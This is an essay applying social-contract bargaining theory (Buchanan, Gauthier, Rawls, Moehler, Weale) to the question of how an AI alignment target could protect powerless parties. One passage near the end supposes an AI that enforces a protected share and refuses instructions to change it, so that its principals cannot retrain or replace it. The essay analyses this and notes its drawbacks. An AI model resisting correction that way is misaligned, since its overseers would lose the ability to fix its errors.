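### Buchanan starts from what people can take

The economist James Buchanan (not the philosopher Allen Buchanan, mentioned earlier) divides the contract into two stages. People first agree on basic rules, including who owns what. Later they trade and make joint decisions within those rules.

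*Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) describes the world Buchanan uses to find a starting point for the first stage. Two people live on a single scarce good, which falls from the sky onto each of them in fixed amounts. Each can spend effort taking the other's portion and guarding their own. Buchanan calls the stable result the "natural distribution", and the parties bargain from there.

In the running example, A and B each receive 50 units a year, but A is the better raider. Once they have raided and guarded as much as each finds worthwhile, A has 40 units, B has 20, and the fighting has used up the other 40. An agreement to stop would save those 40 units. The Nash solution splits the saving equally, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. Since each receives 50 to begin with, B in effect pays A 10 units a year not to attack.

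These shares become property, and the second stage begins. If trade between A and B creates another 20 units, they split the gain and end up with 70 and 50. Both stages benefit A and B, so Buchanan can justify the whole arrangement by mutual advantage. But C gets nothing from it. Even if 10 units a year fell on C as well, A and B could take them without a fight, and C would enter the first stage with nothing to bargain for.

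### Gauthier won't bargain with raiders

Gauthier thinks B would be irrational to keep paying. The payment is supposed to stop A from raiding again, but even without it, A would have 50 units by keeping the peace and only 40 by resuming the fighting. Paying would also encourage other people to start raiding before they bargain. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier as saying that the victim of a seizure who is then offered a deal "may be compelled to accept" but "will not voluntarily comply."

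So a bargain that people will keep has to start from a position free of coercion. Gauthier defines that position with a proviso adapted from John Locke, which forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. Both are judged against what each person could expect if the other were absent. People may still worsen someone else's situation when that is the only way to avoid worsening their own.

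In one of Gauthier's examples, someone who seizes a crop that another person has grown violates the proviso, because the thief benefits from the grower's work and leaves the grower worse off. In another, someone who dumps waste in a river needn't violate it, even if the waste harms people downstream, because if the two sides have no other contact, the polluter is no better off than if nobody lived there.

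The proviso gives people rights before they agree on anything. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) traces how Gauthier builds up these rights. People first have a right to use their own bodies and abilities, then a right to full compensation if someone takes the results of their work, and finally a right to exclusive ownership. Gauthier imagines an island that several families use in common, until a woman called Eve claims part of it for her own family. If she farms it intensively, she can live well on a piece small enough that the others do better on what remains, so she gains without making anyone worse off. For Gauthier, people already have rights like Eve's when the bargaining begins.

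### Why keep a fair bargain?

Gauthier's argument depends on B being disposed to keep fair bargains and to refuse to keep coerced ones. In his 1983 lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he explains why a self-interested person might want this kind of disposition. Two players each show heads or tails. If both show heads, each gets $2, and if both show tails, each gets $1. If they differ, the one who shows tails gets $3 and the other loses $3. Egoists will both show tails, since tails pays more whatever the other player does, and each will get $1. But if both players are disposed to show heads when they expect the other to do so, and can recognise this disposition in each other, they will both show heads and each get $2.

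This argument requires people to be reasonably good at reading one another, but it doesn't depend on repeated play or reputation. Gauthier concedes that cooperators who can't read others may end up worse off than egoists. He had once thought that no such argument could work, writing in 1967 that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral can't have one.

The lecture's argument explains why B might keep a fair bargain, but it's less clear why A should accept B's idea of fairness. B could refuse to accept less than 50 units, but A could just as firmly refuse to accept less than 60. If neither gives in, they fight, and A gets 40 units while B gets 20. Compared with giving in, A loses 10 units and B loses 20, so A has less to lose by holding out. A might even resume the raids to make B give in. A would lose 10 units in a year of fighting and recover them with a single year of renewed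 payments.

Gauthier's argument also assumes that B can stop paying. *Morals by Agreement* holds that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on things like ideology, entrenched history and "differential technologies". An advanced AI system that only A controls would be an extreme differential technology. If the system collects the 10 units itself, the bargain may last even if B thinks it's unfair.

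### What the proviso leaves for C

C gets no share from the proviso, which binds only those who can hope to cooperate. C also has no compliance to withhold, so the argument that protects B from coercion does not apply to C.

Even if the proviso covered C, it wouldn't entitle C to a share. Lehning points out that Gauthier's proviso forbids worsening someone's situation, but not failing to better it. C would have nothing if A and B didn't exist, so they can keep all 100 units without making C worse off.

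An extended proviso would still protect animals from some harms but, oddly, not from others. It would forbid people to catch wild animals for painful experiments, since the experimenters benefit from the animals at the animals' expense. But it would generally allow people to clear a forest for farmland. The farmers would have had the land even if no animals had lived there, so they gain nothing from the animals' presence. It would also allow people alive today to use up resources that people born in 2150 will need, since those alive today would have had the resources even if nobody came after them.

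Torek uses the same kind of reasoning against Gauthier's treatment of A and B. He argues that who the good falls on is an accident, and that if B had been absent, A would have picked up B's 50 units from the ground. Taking them leaves A no better off than A would have been alone, so the proviso doesn't forbid it. If Torek is right, the proviso doesn't protect even B's 50 units, and a designer who wants to protect them needs a stronger rule.

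### Rawls replaces the starting point

Rawls makes the disagreement point irrelevant rather than trying to correct it. As Stark explains in *Contractarianism and cooperation* (2009), Rawls replaces it with the original position, in which the parties choose behind the veil of ignorance.

The parties don't know what their side's fallback is, so they can't use a good one to hold out for more. They start from an equal division, then allow inequalities in wealth only where these do the most for whoever has least. Rawls calls this rule the difference principle.

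Everyone can still gain, but the gains are measured from an equal division. Suppose an equal division would give A, B and C 33.3 units each, while letting A earn more would raise the total to 120 and give them 50, 35 and 35. If no other arrangement would leave the worst off with more than 35, the difference principle selects this one. All three get more than under equal division, and A and B also get more than their old fallbacks of 40 and 20, though both would prefer to split 100 units 60–40 without C.

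Like the design that reset all the fallbacks to zero, this starting point ignores what A could do alone. (It covers C only if C is among those represented, and Rawls assumes that citizens are all able to cooperate.)

Gauthier objects that the difference principle lets less talented people take advantage of more talented ones. He wants to separate what people could get without cooperation from what cooperation adds, so that nobody has to share what they could get without it. Rawls thinks it makes no sense to estimate how much people have gained from belonging to society. Lehning sides with Rawls because talents are only effective within social cooperation and the difference principle compensates the talented as well as the less fortunate.

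Rawls's doubt applies well to an AI race. A may be able to build its own system if talks with B fail, but only with chips, engineers and training text that came from other people, including B. It isn't obvious what A's fallback would be if A had to do without everyone else. Still, if A can walk away tomorrow with the chips it already owns, pointing out this dependence won't make A accept less.

### Two bargains inside one AI

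A proposal on an AI safety forum describes staging mathematically. Everyone alive when the AI starts up is a user, and the AI bargains on their behalf. The disagreement point is that everyone dies, which the proposer considers a natural choice if failing to build a safe AI would kill everyone. A single bargain from this point would give each user something better than death, but it might not be much better for some people, such as an infamous person whom millions of others may want to suffer.

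Suppose six people hate B. Death is worth 0 to everyone, and each of the six will have a life worth 10, or 15 if B is miserable. B's own life is worth 10 if it goes well and 1 if it is miserable. If B does well, the product of all seven gains is 10 million. If B is miserable, it's about 11.4 million. An AI that had to choose outright between these two outcomes would therefore make B miserable. (With only five haters, it would let B do well.)

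To prevent this, the proposer adds an earlier bargain in which people's preferences about one another's experiences have no effect. Write x_i for everything that user i will experience, x_−i for what the other users will experience, and y for any facts that people care about but nobody directly observes. The first bargain replaces user i's utility function u with

(D_i u)(x_i, x_−i, y) = max over x′ of u(x_i, x′, y).

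The AI scores each outcome for user i as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as i would like them. Each hater's score is now 15 whatever happens to B, so only B's own preference makes a difference, and B gets the good life.

The AI then runs a second bargain with everyone's real preferences, using the result of the first as the disagreement point. By their real preferences, B and the six haters each start at 10. Making B miserable would push B below 10, so the second bargain can't do it. It can still find trades that benefit everyone. If Alice's private world contains something that Bob can't stand but Alice barely cares about, and Bob's contains something that Alice can't stand but Bob barely cares about, the AI will remove both.

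Another participant in the discussion pointed out a gap in the protections: A might want to experience B's suffering from the inside, in every detail. A's experiences would then contain what amounts to a simulation of B suffering. Because the first bargain is designed to let people have the experiences they want, the simulation would become part of the disagreement point. B might be horrified, but in the second bargain B could remove it only by offering A something A liked at least as much. If the AI instead treated the simulated person as a user with preferences of its own, someone who wanted to experience Hitler suffering might have to live through Hitler's fondest fantasies.

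The proposer hoped that a more rigorous theory could rule out such cases by excluding the running of another user's mind from what anyone's preferences can cover. The critic doubted that this would stop someone who asked, in effect, for strong evidence that the person suffering was really B. They didn't settle the matter. The example shows how a first stage can do the opposite of what its designer intended, because the victim must make concessions in the bargaining to prevent any harm that the stage fails to rule out.

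This first stage also protects only users. The proposer gave two reasons for counting only people alive at the launch as users. An AI can reliably identify only people who already exist, and only their support is needed to launch it. Future people and animals get whatever the users want for them. The proposer admitted that someone could fill a private world with simulated people of low status and lord it over them. The proposer said this could be bad but would still be better than everyone dying.

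### Does a good second stage justify the first?

Suppose, as before, that A and B can create 20 more units by trading once the basic rules are in place. They could start from Buchanan's distribution, from one with no raiding, or from one with no raiding and 10 units for C.

| First stage | Before trade (A / B / C) | After trade (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares follow raiding power | 60 / 40 / 0 | 70 / 50 / 0 |
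| No raiding | 50 / 50 / 0 | 60 / 60 / 0 |
| No raiding, 10 units for C | 45 / 45 / 10 | 55 / 55 / 10 |

A and B each gain 10 units from trade in all three rows, so C's units don't reduce the gains from the second stage. To this extent the property analogy works, and a designer can truthfully tell A and B that their trade is mutually advantageous. But because the gain is the same in every row, it isn't a reason to choose one first stage over another. A would choose the top row, and both A and B prefer the middle row to the bottom one.

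Even in the bottom row, A and B do better than they would by fighting. As with the original 55–35–10 deal, this means they could accept C's share, but it doesn't explain why C gets it. Moving the share to an earlier stage doesn't explain it either.

In a passage that Eriksson quotes, Vanderschraaf similarly complains that Gauthier's baseline contains "too much of the moral structure" that the final agreement is supposed to produce. People who keep agreements only for mutual advantage have no reason to start from a position where property rights already restrict them. Secure property is one of the main benefits of cooperation, so Vanderschraaf would count it as part of the surplus. He concludes that Gauthier has in effect borrowed Locke's natural rights and no longer has a pure theory of mutual advantage.

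Torek finds the same problem in the story of Eve's island. Her farm succeeds because the others leave it alone. If they do so because they have a duty to, Gauthier has assumed the right he wanted to prove. If they merely happen to leave it alone, her success doesn't show that they must continue to.

Vanderschraaf tries to avoid importing morality into his theory. To choose among the many agreements that self-interested people could keep, he adds a condition called Baseline Consistency, which rules out agreements that people would have to renegotiate if the surplus changed size. He presents this condition as technical, but Eriksson doubts that it's neutral. The condition conflicts with theories on which justice matters only until everyone reaches a certain level of welfare, and many people find such theories attractive.

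Weithman (2021) raises a similar worry in *Justice & its motives*. He argues that Baseline Consistency is plausible only because of principles that come before Vanderschraaf's conventions of justice. Vanderschraaf holds that people follow the conventions because they expect to lose by breaking them. Weithman thinks this doesn't explain why they would care about the earlier principles. He therefore suspects that Vanderschraaf goes outside mutual advantage, as Vanderschraaf accuses others of doing.

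Perhaps the parties could agree on the first stage too. Lehning suggests that Gauthier's theory would be stronger with two agreements, one that sets people's rights and another that divides the surplus. But the earlier agreement would need its own disagreement point. If that point reflects real power, the result is Buchanan's, and C gets nothing. If someone makes it fair, they need a reason to, and a third agreement would raise the same problem.

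Some contractarians hope to stop the regress by showing that a fair starting point follows from rationality itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is still disputed. Thrasher (2014) argued that contractarians aren't entitled to assume the parties start in symmetrical positions, while Thoma (2015) defended such assumptions. Even if Thoma is right, symmetry among the parties helps C only if C is one of them.

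### Who decides, and why would A agree?

An AI designer has to make many first-stage choices that the parties themselves would dispute. Gauthier made one when he let people bring unequal talents to the bargain but imagined an ideally rational representative speaking for each of them, so that nobody gains by being the better negotiator. Lehning finds this ad hoc, because if A may profit from being stronger than B, it is unclear why A may not also profit from being more persuasive.

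The two-bargain proposal has a similar feature. Each user gets an "AI lawyer" that negotiates as well as possible on their behalf. Someone also has to filter the users, because even one person who would rather see everyone dead than accept any available future could make agreement impossible. The participants agreed that some filtering was necessary, but one saw no principled rule for it. Filtering may be sensible, but whoever writes the rule takes away some people's bargaining power before the bargaining begins, without their agreement.

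The haters might not accept the first bargain either. In the example, each of them gets 15 from a single bargain and only 10 from the staged one. Both are much better than death, so they should agree if death is the only alternative. But a government or company that could build its own AI wouldn't regard everyone's death as its fallback. It would compare the staged bargain with what it could get alone.

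Someone with leverage could make the powerful accept a first stage that protects C. Suppose the engineers whom A and B need refuse to build any system without a welfare floor. A and B would then accept the floor out of self-interest, since 58 and 38 units are far better for them than having no system. This may be the most realistic way for protections to get into an AI system. But the engineers are now bargaining too, and they want C to be safe. A and B's selfish reason to accept the floor depends on the engineers demanding it for moral reasons, and it disappears if A and B find engineers who don't care.

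### How much is left to bargain over?

A large enough first stage leaves nothing for the second to do. The original fallbacks of 40 and 20 show how quickly this happens.

| Reserved for C | Surplus left for A and B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

If the designer reserves 10 of the 100 units for C in the first stage, the bargain settles who gets 30. C's share and the fallbacks determine the other 70. If the designer reserves 30 units, the bargain settles only 10. Both parties still benefit from the deal, but calling the target "bargained" would then be rather misleading.

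The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about contractarianism in general. If the theory needs moral norms to secure an agreement, it isn't clear what the agreement contributes. This doubt has a good answer when the first stage is small. Property law leaves the buyer and seller to agree on the price of a house, and a ban on torturing C might leave the parties to settle nearly all of their disagreements. The answer gets weaker with each further question the designer decides in advance.

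Counting units can also understate the effect of a protection. A rule that no AI may help build weapons could take very little from A and B overall and still remove the only thing A wanted to bargain about.

### Can the powerful reopen the first stage?

Justifying the protections before the bargain doesn't stop the bargainers from changing them later. Buyers and sellers can't change property law in the middle of a sale, but they can lobby a parliament to change it afterwards. A and B could likewise agree to abolish C's reserved share, and C couldn't stop them.

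B is in a better position, because A needs B's agreement to change their deal peacefully. But a change in power can still undo the deal. Under Buchanan's terms, A gets 60 units from keeping the peace. If a new weapon would let A end up with 65 by fighting, A has a reason to demand a new first stage, and B has a reason to offer one before the fighting starts.

Gauthier's own views suggest another reason for A and B to reopen it. According to Svejda's *Irrelevance and Evaluation* (2010), Gauthier thinks people will regard an agreement as tainted or unstable once they realise that it rests on a morality they never agreed to. His remedy is for them to ask what they would accept before society and morality existed. Svejda objects that a person in that situation would be so unlike us that their choices would be irrelevant to us. For C, the remedy is worse than the problem, because A and B would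 discover that C's share came from the designer, ask what they would have accepted without it, and arrive at 60–40.

An AI system could make the first stage much harder to reopen than any property law. If it enforced C's share and refused instructions to change it, and A and B could not retrain or replace it, they could not undo the arrangement even if they regretted it. But they would first have to let someone build the system, while they could still refuse. Such a system would also preserve its designer's mistakes. If the designer had left fish off the list of protected beings, nobody could add them later, even if A and B had come to care about fish.

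## Can one target rest on both mutual advantage and moral duty?

A designer could say openly that leaving C with nothing would be wrong, and still maintain that A's 55 units and B's 35 come from a bargain. This concedes the lost-rationale claim but not the other two. In this hybrid design, moral duty justifies C's 10 units and mutual advantage justifies how A and B divide the other 90.

Only premise 5 rules out a target that rests on both mutual advantage and moral duty, because it treats any moral reason to count the powerless as a reason to ignore power altogether. Hume's moral theory allows both kinds of reason, and some recent philosophers have tried to combine them in other ways. Barry and others think such combinations are incoherent.

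### Humanity beside justice

On Sugden's reading, Hume used "justice" for three rules: people keep what they possess, property changes hands by consent, and people perform their promises. Everyone gains when these rules are generally obeyed, which explains how they could arise among self-interested people. Moral approval came later, when societies grew larger and individuals were more tempted to cheat. Bystanders who saw someone cheated shared the victim's distress and blamed the cheat. Duties of humanity didn't have to develop this way, because people sympathise directly with someone in need, such as a hungry child.

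Both kinds of duty are therefore moral, and both depend on sympathy. If A breaks a promise to B, people blame A because B has lost something B was counting on, and if A lets C starve, they blame A because C is starving. Neither reaction requires asking whether A should have had 55 units in the first place.

Sugden's example of the sick workers shows how a duty of humanity can be added to a bargain. The workers start with a rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute to the collection. Sugden thinks it is a small mental step to reinterpret this as a rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can. The change brings in people who can never contribute, but it doesn't alter what the other workers owe one another. If premise 5 were true of their reason for making the change, they would also have had to reconsider those obligations.

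Hume's later work is more vulnerable to the objection. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* he argued that public utility is the sole origin of justice. People who approve of a rule because it is useful to the public can ask whether a more equal division would be more useful still. It often would be if extra units matter less to those who have more. Sugden relies instead on the earlier *Treatise*, where Hume stresses that every individual gains from the rules. So Hume's support for a hybrid depends partly on whether one reads the *Enquiry* or the *Treatise*.

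Hume was also explaining why people feel obligations. A designer needs more than that, since A may feel no sympathy for C and still want to know why C gets 10 units. But Hume's account shows that people can feel a duty to C without feeling any need to be impartial between A and B.

### Barry's charge against Rawls

Barry thought that Rawls had combined two incompatible theories. Rawls followed Hume in holding that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability, because the strong would otherwise have nothing to gain from it. But he also followed Kant in holding that people have claims to justice because they are persons, with a capacity for morality. Stark argues that these conflict because being a person can't be enough for a claim to justice if rough equality of ability is also necessary.

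Rawls later dropped the condition of equal ability, but he assumed that all citizens could cooperate throughout their lives and postponed the problem of severe disability. Stark thinks personhood and reciprocity can work together if they answer different questions. Personhood explains why people have claims at all. Reciprocity governs how those who cooperate should divide what they produce, because the main danger among them is exploitation. People who can't cooperate risk neglect instead, so they need separate principles that meet their needs and preserve their self-respect.

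Her best example compares a truck driver, a day-care worker and a severely impaired person. Someone can consistently think that neither worker's talents entitle them to a larger share than the other, and that the third person's inability to work bears on what that person should get. A fact about ability can matter for one moral question and not for another, and a defender of the hybrid needs to be able to say the same about power.

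Stark also distinguishes two senses of mutual advantage. In the strict sense, all contributors gain and nobody else does. In the relaxed sense, all contributors gain, but other people may too. The 55–35–10 deal passes only the relaxed test. But like Vanderschraaf's version, that test allows C's share without explaining it, and Stark explains the share by appeal to personhood.

Her reading answers the charge of incoherence fairly well, but it supports a bargained target less than it seems to, because both parts of her theory are moral. The contributors divide what they produce according to Rawls's difference principle, which lets nobody gain from having a better fallback, so A and B would not end up with 55 and 35. Someone who adopts her whole theory accepts the disguise claim and rejects only the aggregation claim.

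The two parts also can't be fully separated. People who can't cooperate still live under institutions that others design, and Stark argues that we can't infer what they would accept from what full cooperators would choose. The philosopher Eva Kittay concludes that a theory must address dependency from the start, with one set of principles for everybody. Stark replies that a single set might not be justifiable to either group, but she concedes that after writing both parts we might have to change the first drastically. The same problem arises for C. If A and B agree to clear a forest, the animals living there may not benefit much from a separate clause that reserves 10 units for them.

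Personhood may not cover animals. Lister accepts that, on his account of justice as a relationship of mutual respect, people can't owe justice to beings who could never have a sense of justice. He doesn't consider this a flaw, because causing pointless suffering would still violate a duty of humanity. He also worries that extending justice to more beings would make it less demanding. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants a theory that includes people with severe mental disabilities, and she ends up supporting an "ample social minimum", which is less egalitarian than the difference principle. If a duty can cover more beings because it requires less for each of them, then extending protection to C doesn't have to include equality.

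### Moehler's guaranteed starting point

The philosopher Michael Moehler (2010) argues in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* that the ordinary Nash solution can't keep the peace, because it may leave people without enough to live on. His "stabilized" version meets basic needs first and divides the rest according to bargaining power.

Messina and Wiens (2020) explain in *Morals From Rationality Alone?* that the minimum applies before the bargaining starts, when anyone whose fallback is too low to meet their basic needs gets a higher one. Suppose that A and B, without C, each need 30 units to live, and that B's fallback is 20. The usual deal gives B 40, so a floor of 30 under the final result would change nothing. Moehler's method raises B's fallback to 30, which leaves a surplus of 30 for the two to share, and B ends up with 45.

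The guarantee applies only "if the goods that are in dispute permit it". When both parties start below subsistence and there isn't enough to bring both up to it, the ordinary Nash solution applies.

| Units each party needs | Starting points (A, B) | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 20 | 60, 40 |
| 30 | 40, 30 | 55, 45 |
| 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 | 40, 20, because 100 units can't cover both | 60, 40 |

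B does better as the minimum rises, until the parties together need more than is available. B then loses its protection and falls back to 40 units, though it needs 60.

The formula shows that a guaranteed minimum is consistent with unequal bargaining power above it. But Moehler's reason for the minimum is prudential. In *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* (2023), he asks what people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the strong or the weak party in future conflicts. He argues that they would insist on enough to survive, because people who don't get it will take what they need by force. They would also want the minimum as a starting point, so that the weakest could share in the later gains from peace and wouldn't be stuck at subsistence.

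Messina and Wiens built a game-theoretic model of this argument and concluded that it needs assumptions beyond ordinary instrumental rationality. Moehler answers that he never tried to derive morality from rational choice alone. He also relies on the Hobbesian assumption that people are by nature equal enough to threaten one another. The assumption is non-moral, but it is false of C. If C counted as a party, with a starting point of 4 units, C would get 16, more than an ordinary trustee could win. But nobody has to fear that C will return to violence. *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable* (2019) addresses this problem by examining whether Moehler's principle can protect animals and the weakest members of society.

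Animals can do better at the other level of Moehler's theory, which he calls a multilevel social contract. As long as the members of a society agree on their moral rules, they can adopt any rules they like, including a ban on cruelty to animals. The bargaining formula applies only to conflicts that threaten the peace and that every other nonviolent method has failed to settle. The Mercatus Center's (2019) account of Moehler's book describes the two levels as suited to different circumstances, with ordinary morality for societies that have enough consensus and minimal morality for those that don't.

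This gives a designer a workable order, with moral agreement before bargaining. But people lack moral agreement in the cases that made a bargained target attractive. Disputes over animal welfare seldom threaten the peace, so C might be safe most of the time. Still, if A were willing to fight for the freedom to mistreat C, the question would move to bargaining, where C has no place, and this would give A a reason to escalate.

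### Weale's agreement among equals

Albert Weale tries to reconcile mutual advantage with impartiality. In *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (Weale, 2013), he argues that justice emerges from agreements among political associates with approximately equal power. His model is the common property regime, where people who depend on a shared resource, such as a fishery, jointly make the rules for its use, and producers keep the full fruits of their labour. Castiglione (2015), in *The Logic of Social Cooperation for Mutual Advantage*, says that Weale's social contract rests on mutual advantage, deliberative rationality and rough equality of bargaining power.

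When power is equal, self-interest and impartiality can lead to the same division. If A and B both had a fallback of 30, the Nash solution would give them 50 units each, and someone dividing the units without knowing which party was which would do the same. A designer could then defend the result on either ground.

But A and B have unequal fallbacks of 40 and 20, and Weale's critics ask what justifies starting from equality. In *Justice and Constructivism*, Matravers (2015) is sympathetic to mutual advantage but argues that Weale's commitment to equality comes from outside the process that is supposed to construct justice. Weale chose common property regimes because their circumstances make it plausible that the resulting agreements are just. That is a sensible reason, but it already relies on a view about which circumstances are fair.

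*Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* (2017) argues that impartiality and mutual advantage are incompatible and that Barry's position is better than Gauthier's. It also argues that deliberative democracy needs material equality as well as equal power, and questions whether workers should keep everything they produce.

Calling mutual advantage and moral duty incompatible seems too strong, because they agree when power happens to be equal. But Weale's theory can't support a hybrid that keeps the 55–35 split. A designer who resets both fallbacks to 30 because unequal power is unfair has rejected A's larger share before considering C.

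Equal power among the parties to an agreement also doesn't protect those outside it. For example, an agreement among fishers can be fair to all of them and give nothing to the fish. Weale suggests that a sense of justice requires people to attend to the claims of those without power, but an agreement among equals doesn't produce that requirement. Cordelli (2015), in *Democratic Justice and the Boundaries Problem*, examines whom Weale's contract includes and leaves out. One worry is that justice will be missing where people need it most, especially between countries.

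### Does the reason for protecting C condemn A's larger share?

A's 55 units depend on power, just as C's exclusion would. Barry could therefore ask why a designer accepts power's effect on A's share but objects to its effect on C. Whether the designer has a good answer depends on why they protect C.

| Reason for giving C a share | What it implies for A and B |
|---|---|
| Power shouldn't affect anyone's share | The 55–35 split is unjust too |
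| People should be compensated for undeserved disadvantages | B has a claim if B's weaker fallback is undeserved |
| Nobody should have less than they need | B has a claim only if 35 units is too little |
| Nobody may attack or plunder others | B has a claim if A's better fallback comes from attacking B |
| Those who can't contribute shouldn't suffer for it | Nothing, since both can contribute |

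Lister describes an argument by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that explains why the first reason in the table applies beyond C's share. If a racist employer prefers workers of your race, and you believe that race is irrelevant to what people should earn, Shiffrin argues that you can't use the employer's racism to bargain for a higher salary. You needn't devote your life to ending racism, but you can't rely on a reason you have rejected. In the same way, if A agrees that C should have 10 units because power is irrelevant to people's shares, A can't demand 55 because it has the better fallback.

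A duty to meet C's needs doesn't spread like this, though it can affect part of the bargain. Stark borrows an example from Barry in which Mary and Marty will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Mary doesn't much care whether she gets anything, while Marty is desperate, so she holds out for $75 and he accepts $25. Suppose Marty needs $40 for medicine. Someone who protects C because C is in need should also make sure Marty gets $40. But his need doesn't determine who should get the other $60.

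A rule against plunder can also change the split between A and B. In Buchanan's story, A's advantage over B came from raiding. If the designer protects C because nobody may live by plundering others, the raids on B have to stop too, which leads to the 45–45–10 split. But if A has the better fallback because it built a good AI system of its own, the rule doesn't change the 55–35 split.

Premise 5 is therefore true of some reasons for protecting C and false of others. It is probably most tempting when people call C "powerless", because the word suggests that the problem is C's lack of power. A designer who means that C is hungry or in pain should say so, which will change the answer to A and B.

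Barry had another reason for rejecting mutual advantage. As Lister explains, he thought that where power is very unequal, the strong can dominate instead of cooperating, so a requirement of mutual benefit allows deeply unjust rules. A hybrid that protects only C still has this problem between A and B. Suppose A's fallback rises to 90, B's falls to 0, and C has a floor of 4. A and B then split the surplus of 6 equally, so A gets 93 units and B gets 3, which is less than C gets even though B contributes to the arrangement. This is a good objection to that hybrid, but a floor that also covered B would remove the worst of the injustice without abolishing the bargain.

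### What each protection commits the designer to

A trustee who bargains for C needs to know how much better off C is with 10 units than with 5. If C's welfare rises in proportion to its units, the trustee gets C 13.3 units, as before. If it rises with the square root of the units, A gets 56, B gets 36 and C gets 8. A cow can show that it prefers one field to another, but not which of these curves describes its welfare, so someone else has to choose the curve.

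The designer also has to give C a weight, and this choice is easy to confuse with the choice of how to describe C's welfare. Giving C half the weight of A or B means taking the square root of C's gain before multiplying, so C again gets 8 units. A designer could therefore reduce C's weight while appearing only to describe C's welfare. Of the three protections, a bargaining trustee comes closest to impartial aggregation, because it puts C's gains and everyone else's into one formula. But having a trustee doesn't require equal weights, and A's fallback still affects the result.

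A designer who reserves a share for C needs a principle of distribution to explain why C gets 10 units and not 5 or 33, and, if C is a group, how its members should divide them. The principle might refer to need, to numbers, or to what C had before A and B arrived. Some of these principles also determine what A and B should get. If C gets a third because there are three parties and each should have an equal share, then A and B should each get a third as well. But if wild animals get a tenth of the land because they need that much to survive, people can still divide the rest by bargaining.

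A constraint can avoid comparing C's gains with anybody else's losses. It might rest on a right, such as the right not to be tortured, that benefits to any number of other people can't outweigh. Or it might rest on sufficiency, the view that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. A designer who accepts sufficiency has to decide how much is enough for C, but if 4 units are enough, they don't have to decide how much a fifth is worth.

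Scanlon offers another way to speak for C without aggregation. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he considers a trustee who would object to principles on behalf of beings who can't assess reasons. He thinks such a trustee is appropriate for severely disabled human beings, and leaves open whether the same is true for other animals.

This trustee has a different job from one who bargains. Suppose a principle allows farmers to keep a hen in severe pain, which costs the hen 100 units of welfare and saves each of a million shoppers a tiny amount of money, worth 0.001 units. The shoppers gain 1,000 units in total, so a rule that adds up welfare would permit the practice. But under Scanlon's one-by-one comparison, the hen's trustee can complain of a loss of 100, while no shopper can complain of losing more than 0.001 if the practice ends. The trustee can therefore reject the principle, even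 though the hen has no bargaining power.

A designer who used Scanlon's test for every term would also have to let B object to the 55–35 split. The whole target would then rest on a moral theory, though not an aggregative one. A designer who used the test only for severe harms could let A and B bargain over everything else, but would need a reason for that limit. The reason might be how serious the harms are. Many people think torture needs a kind of moral justification that the price of a house doesn't.

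Constraints also raise problems about numbers. If each being like C needs 4 units and the surplus is 40, the designer can provide for ten of them but not for twelve. Dividing the 40 units equally among twelve leaves all of them below the floor, while providing fully for ten leaves two with nothing. Choosing the second option because it brings more beings up to the floor is a limited kind of aggregation. Rights raise similar questions when the harm is uncertain. Almost any use of land carries some risk of killing an animal painfully, so a ban on such killing must either set an acceptable level of risk or cover only deliberate harm. These are gaps in a non-aggregative theory, but a designer who compares numbers when there isn't enough for everyone doesn't have to weigh every interest equally the rest of the time.

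### What a hybrid has to settle

A hybrid target needs a rule about whom each part covers. Protecting the powerless and letting everyone else bargain works badly because power comes in degrees. If C has a reserved share of 10 units and then learns how to destroy one unit, C is no longer powerless and has to bargain. C could get at most 1 unit for not destroying it, so C would lose at least 9 units by becoming slightly stronger. The case in which B gets 3 units and C gets 4 has the same cause.

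The protection should therefore not depend on a being's power, and people who do better by bargaining will never need it. This matters particularly for AI. Stark counts people as unable to cooperate if, at their society's level of technology, they couldn't take part even with a real effort to accommodate them. If AI systems come to do most work, a great many people could become unable to cooperate in this sense without any change in themselves, but they would keep the protection they already had.

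The designer also has to decide which part takes priority when the two conflict. Bans on cruelty can usually come first, because A and B can refrain from torturing C however little they have. Transfers to C are harder to put first, because reserving a share larger than the surplus prevents any deal. Moehler's proviso avoids this deadlock, but it drops the minimum entirely when the surplus is too small to cover it. Defining C's share as a fraction of the surplus keeps A and B in the deal, but lets A shrink that share by improving its own fallback.

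The hardest of these questions is how large C's share should be, and the answer depends partly on the reason for protecting C. Lister considers the view that undeserved disadvantage is unjust in itself. This view seems to require a society to spend vast resources on ever smaller improvements for its most disabled member, since that person remains worse off through no fault of their own. Kymlicka hopes to limit this spending with Ronald Dworkin's idea of hypothetical insurance, which sets compensation by the cover people would have bought in advance. Premiums for full cover would be so high that talented people would have to work as hard as they can in their best-paid job. Lister answers that this doesn't justify a limit if undeserved disadvantage is what matters, because the talented may still be better off overall.

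A duty to meet C's needs ends when C has enough, so if 4 units are enough, the duty is complete at 4. But "enough" could mean survival, freedom from pain or a flourishing life, and for a wild animal those might require very different amounts of land. A and B can't settle the figure by bargaining, because each of them gains from a lower one. Someone has to choose it on C's behalf and defend it to the people who will get less as a result.

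## What happens when AI proposals count everyone affected?

A hybrid design is easiest to defend when its designer says which terms rest on mutual advantage and which on moral duty. Published proposals for AI don't always separate the two. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, define a contract by what self-interested parties gain from it, but they also want AI to reflect the interests of everyone a decision affects. They give a formula for this, so we can check what happens to someone like C.

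Their ideal is the agreement that rational people would negotiate if they had perfect information and unlimited time. An AI system can't work this out for every decision, so it should choose among easier methods, such as following a rule, copying a precedent or simulating a negotiation, and put in more effort only when the extra accuracy justifies it. Cognitive scientists call this kind of trade-off "resource-rational". For new problems that involve many parties, the best method may be to bring real people together, as citizens' assemblies do.

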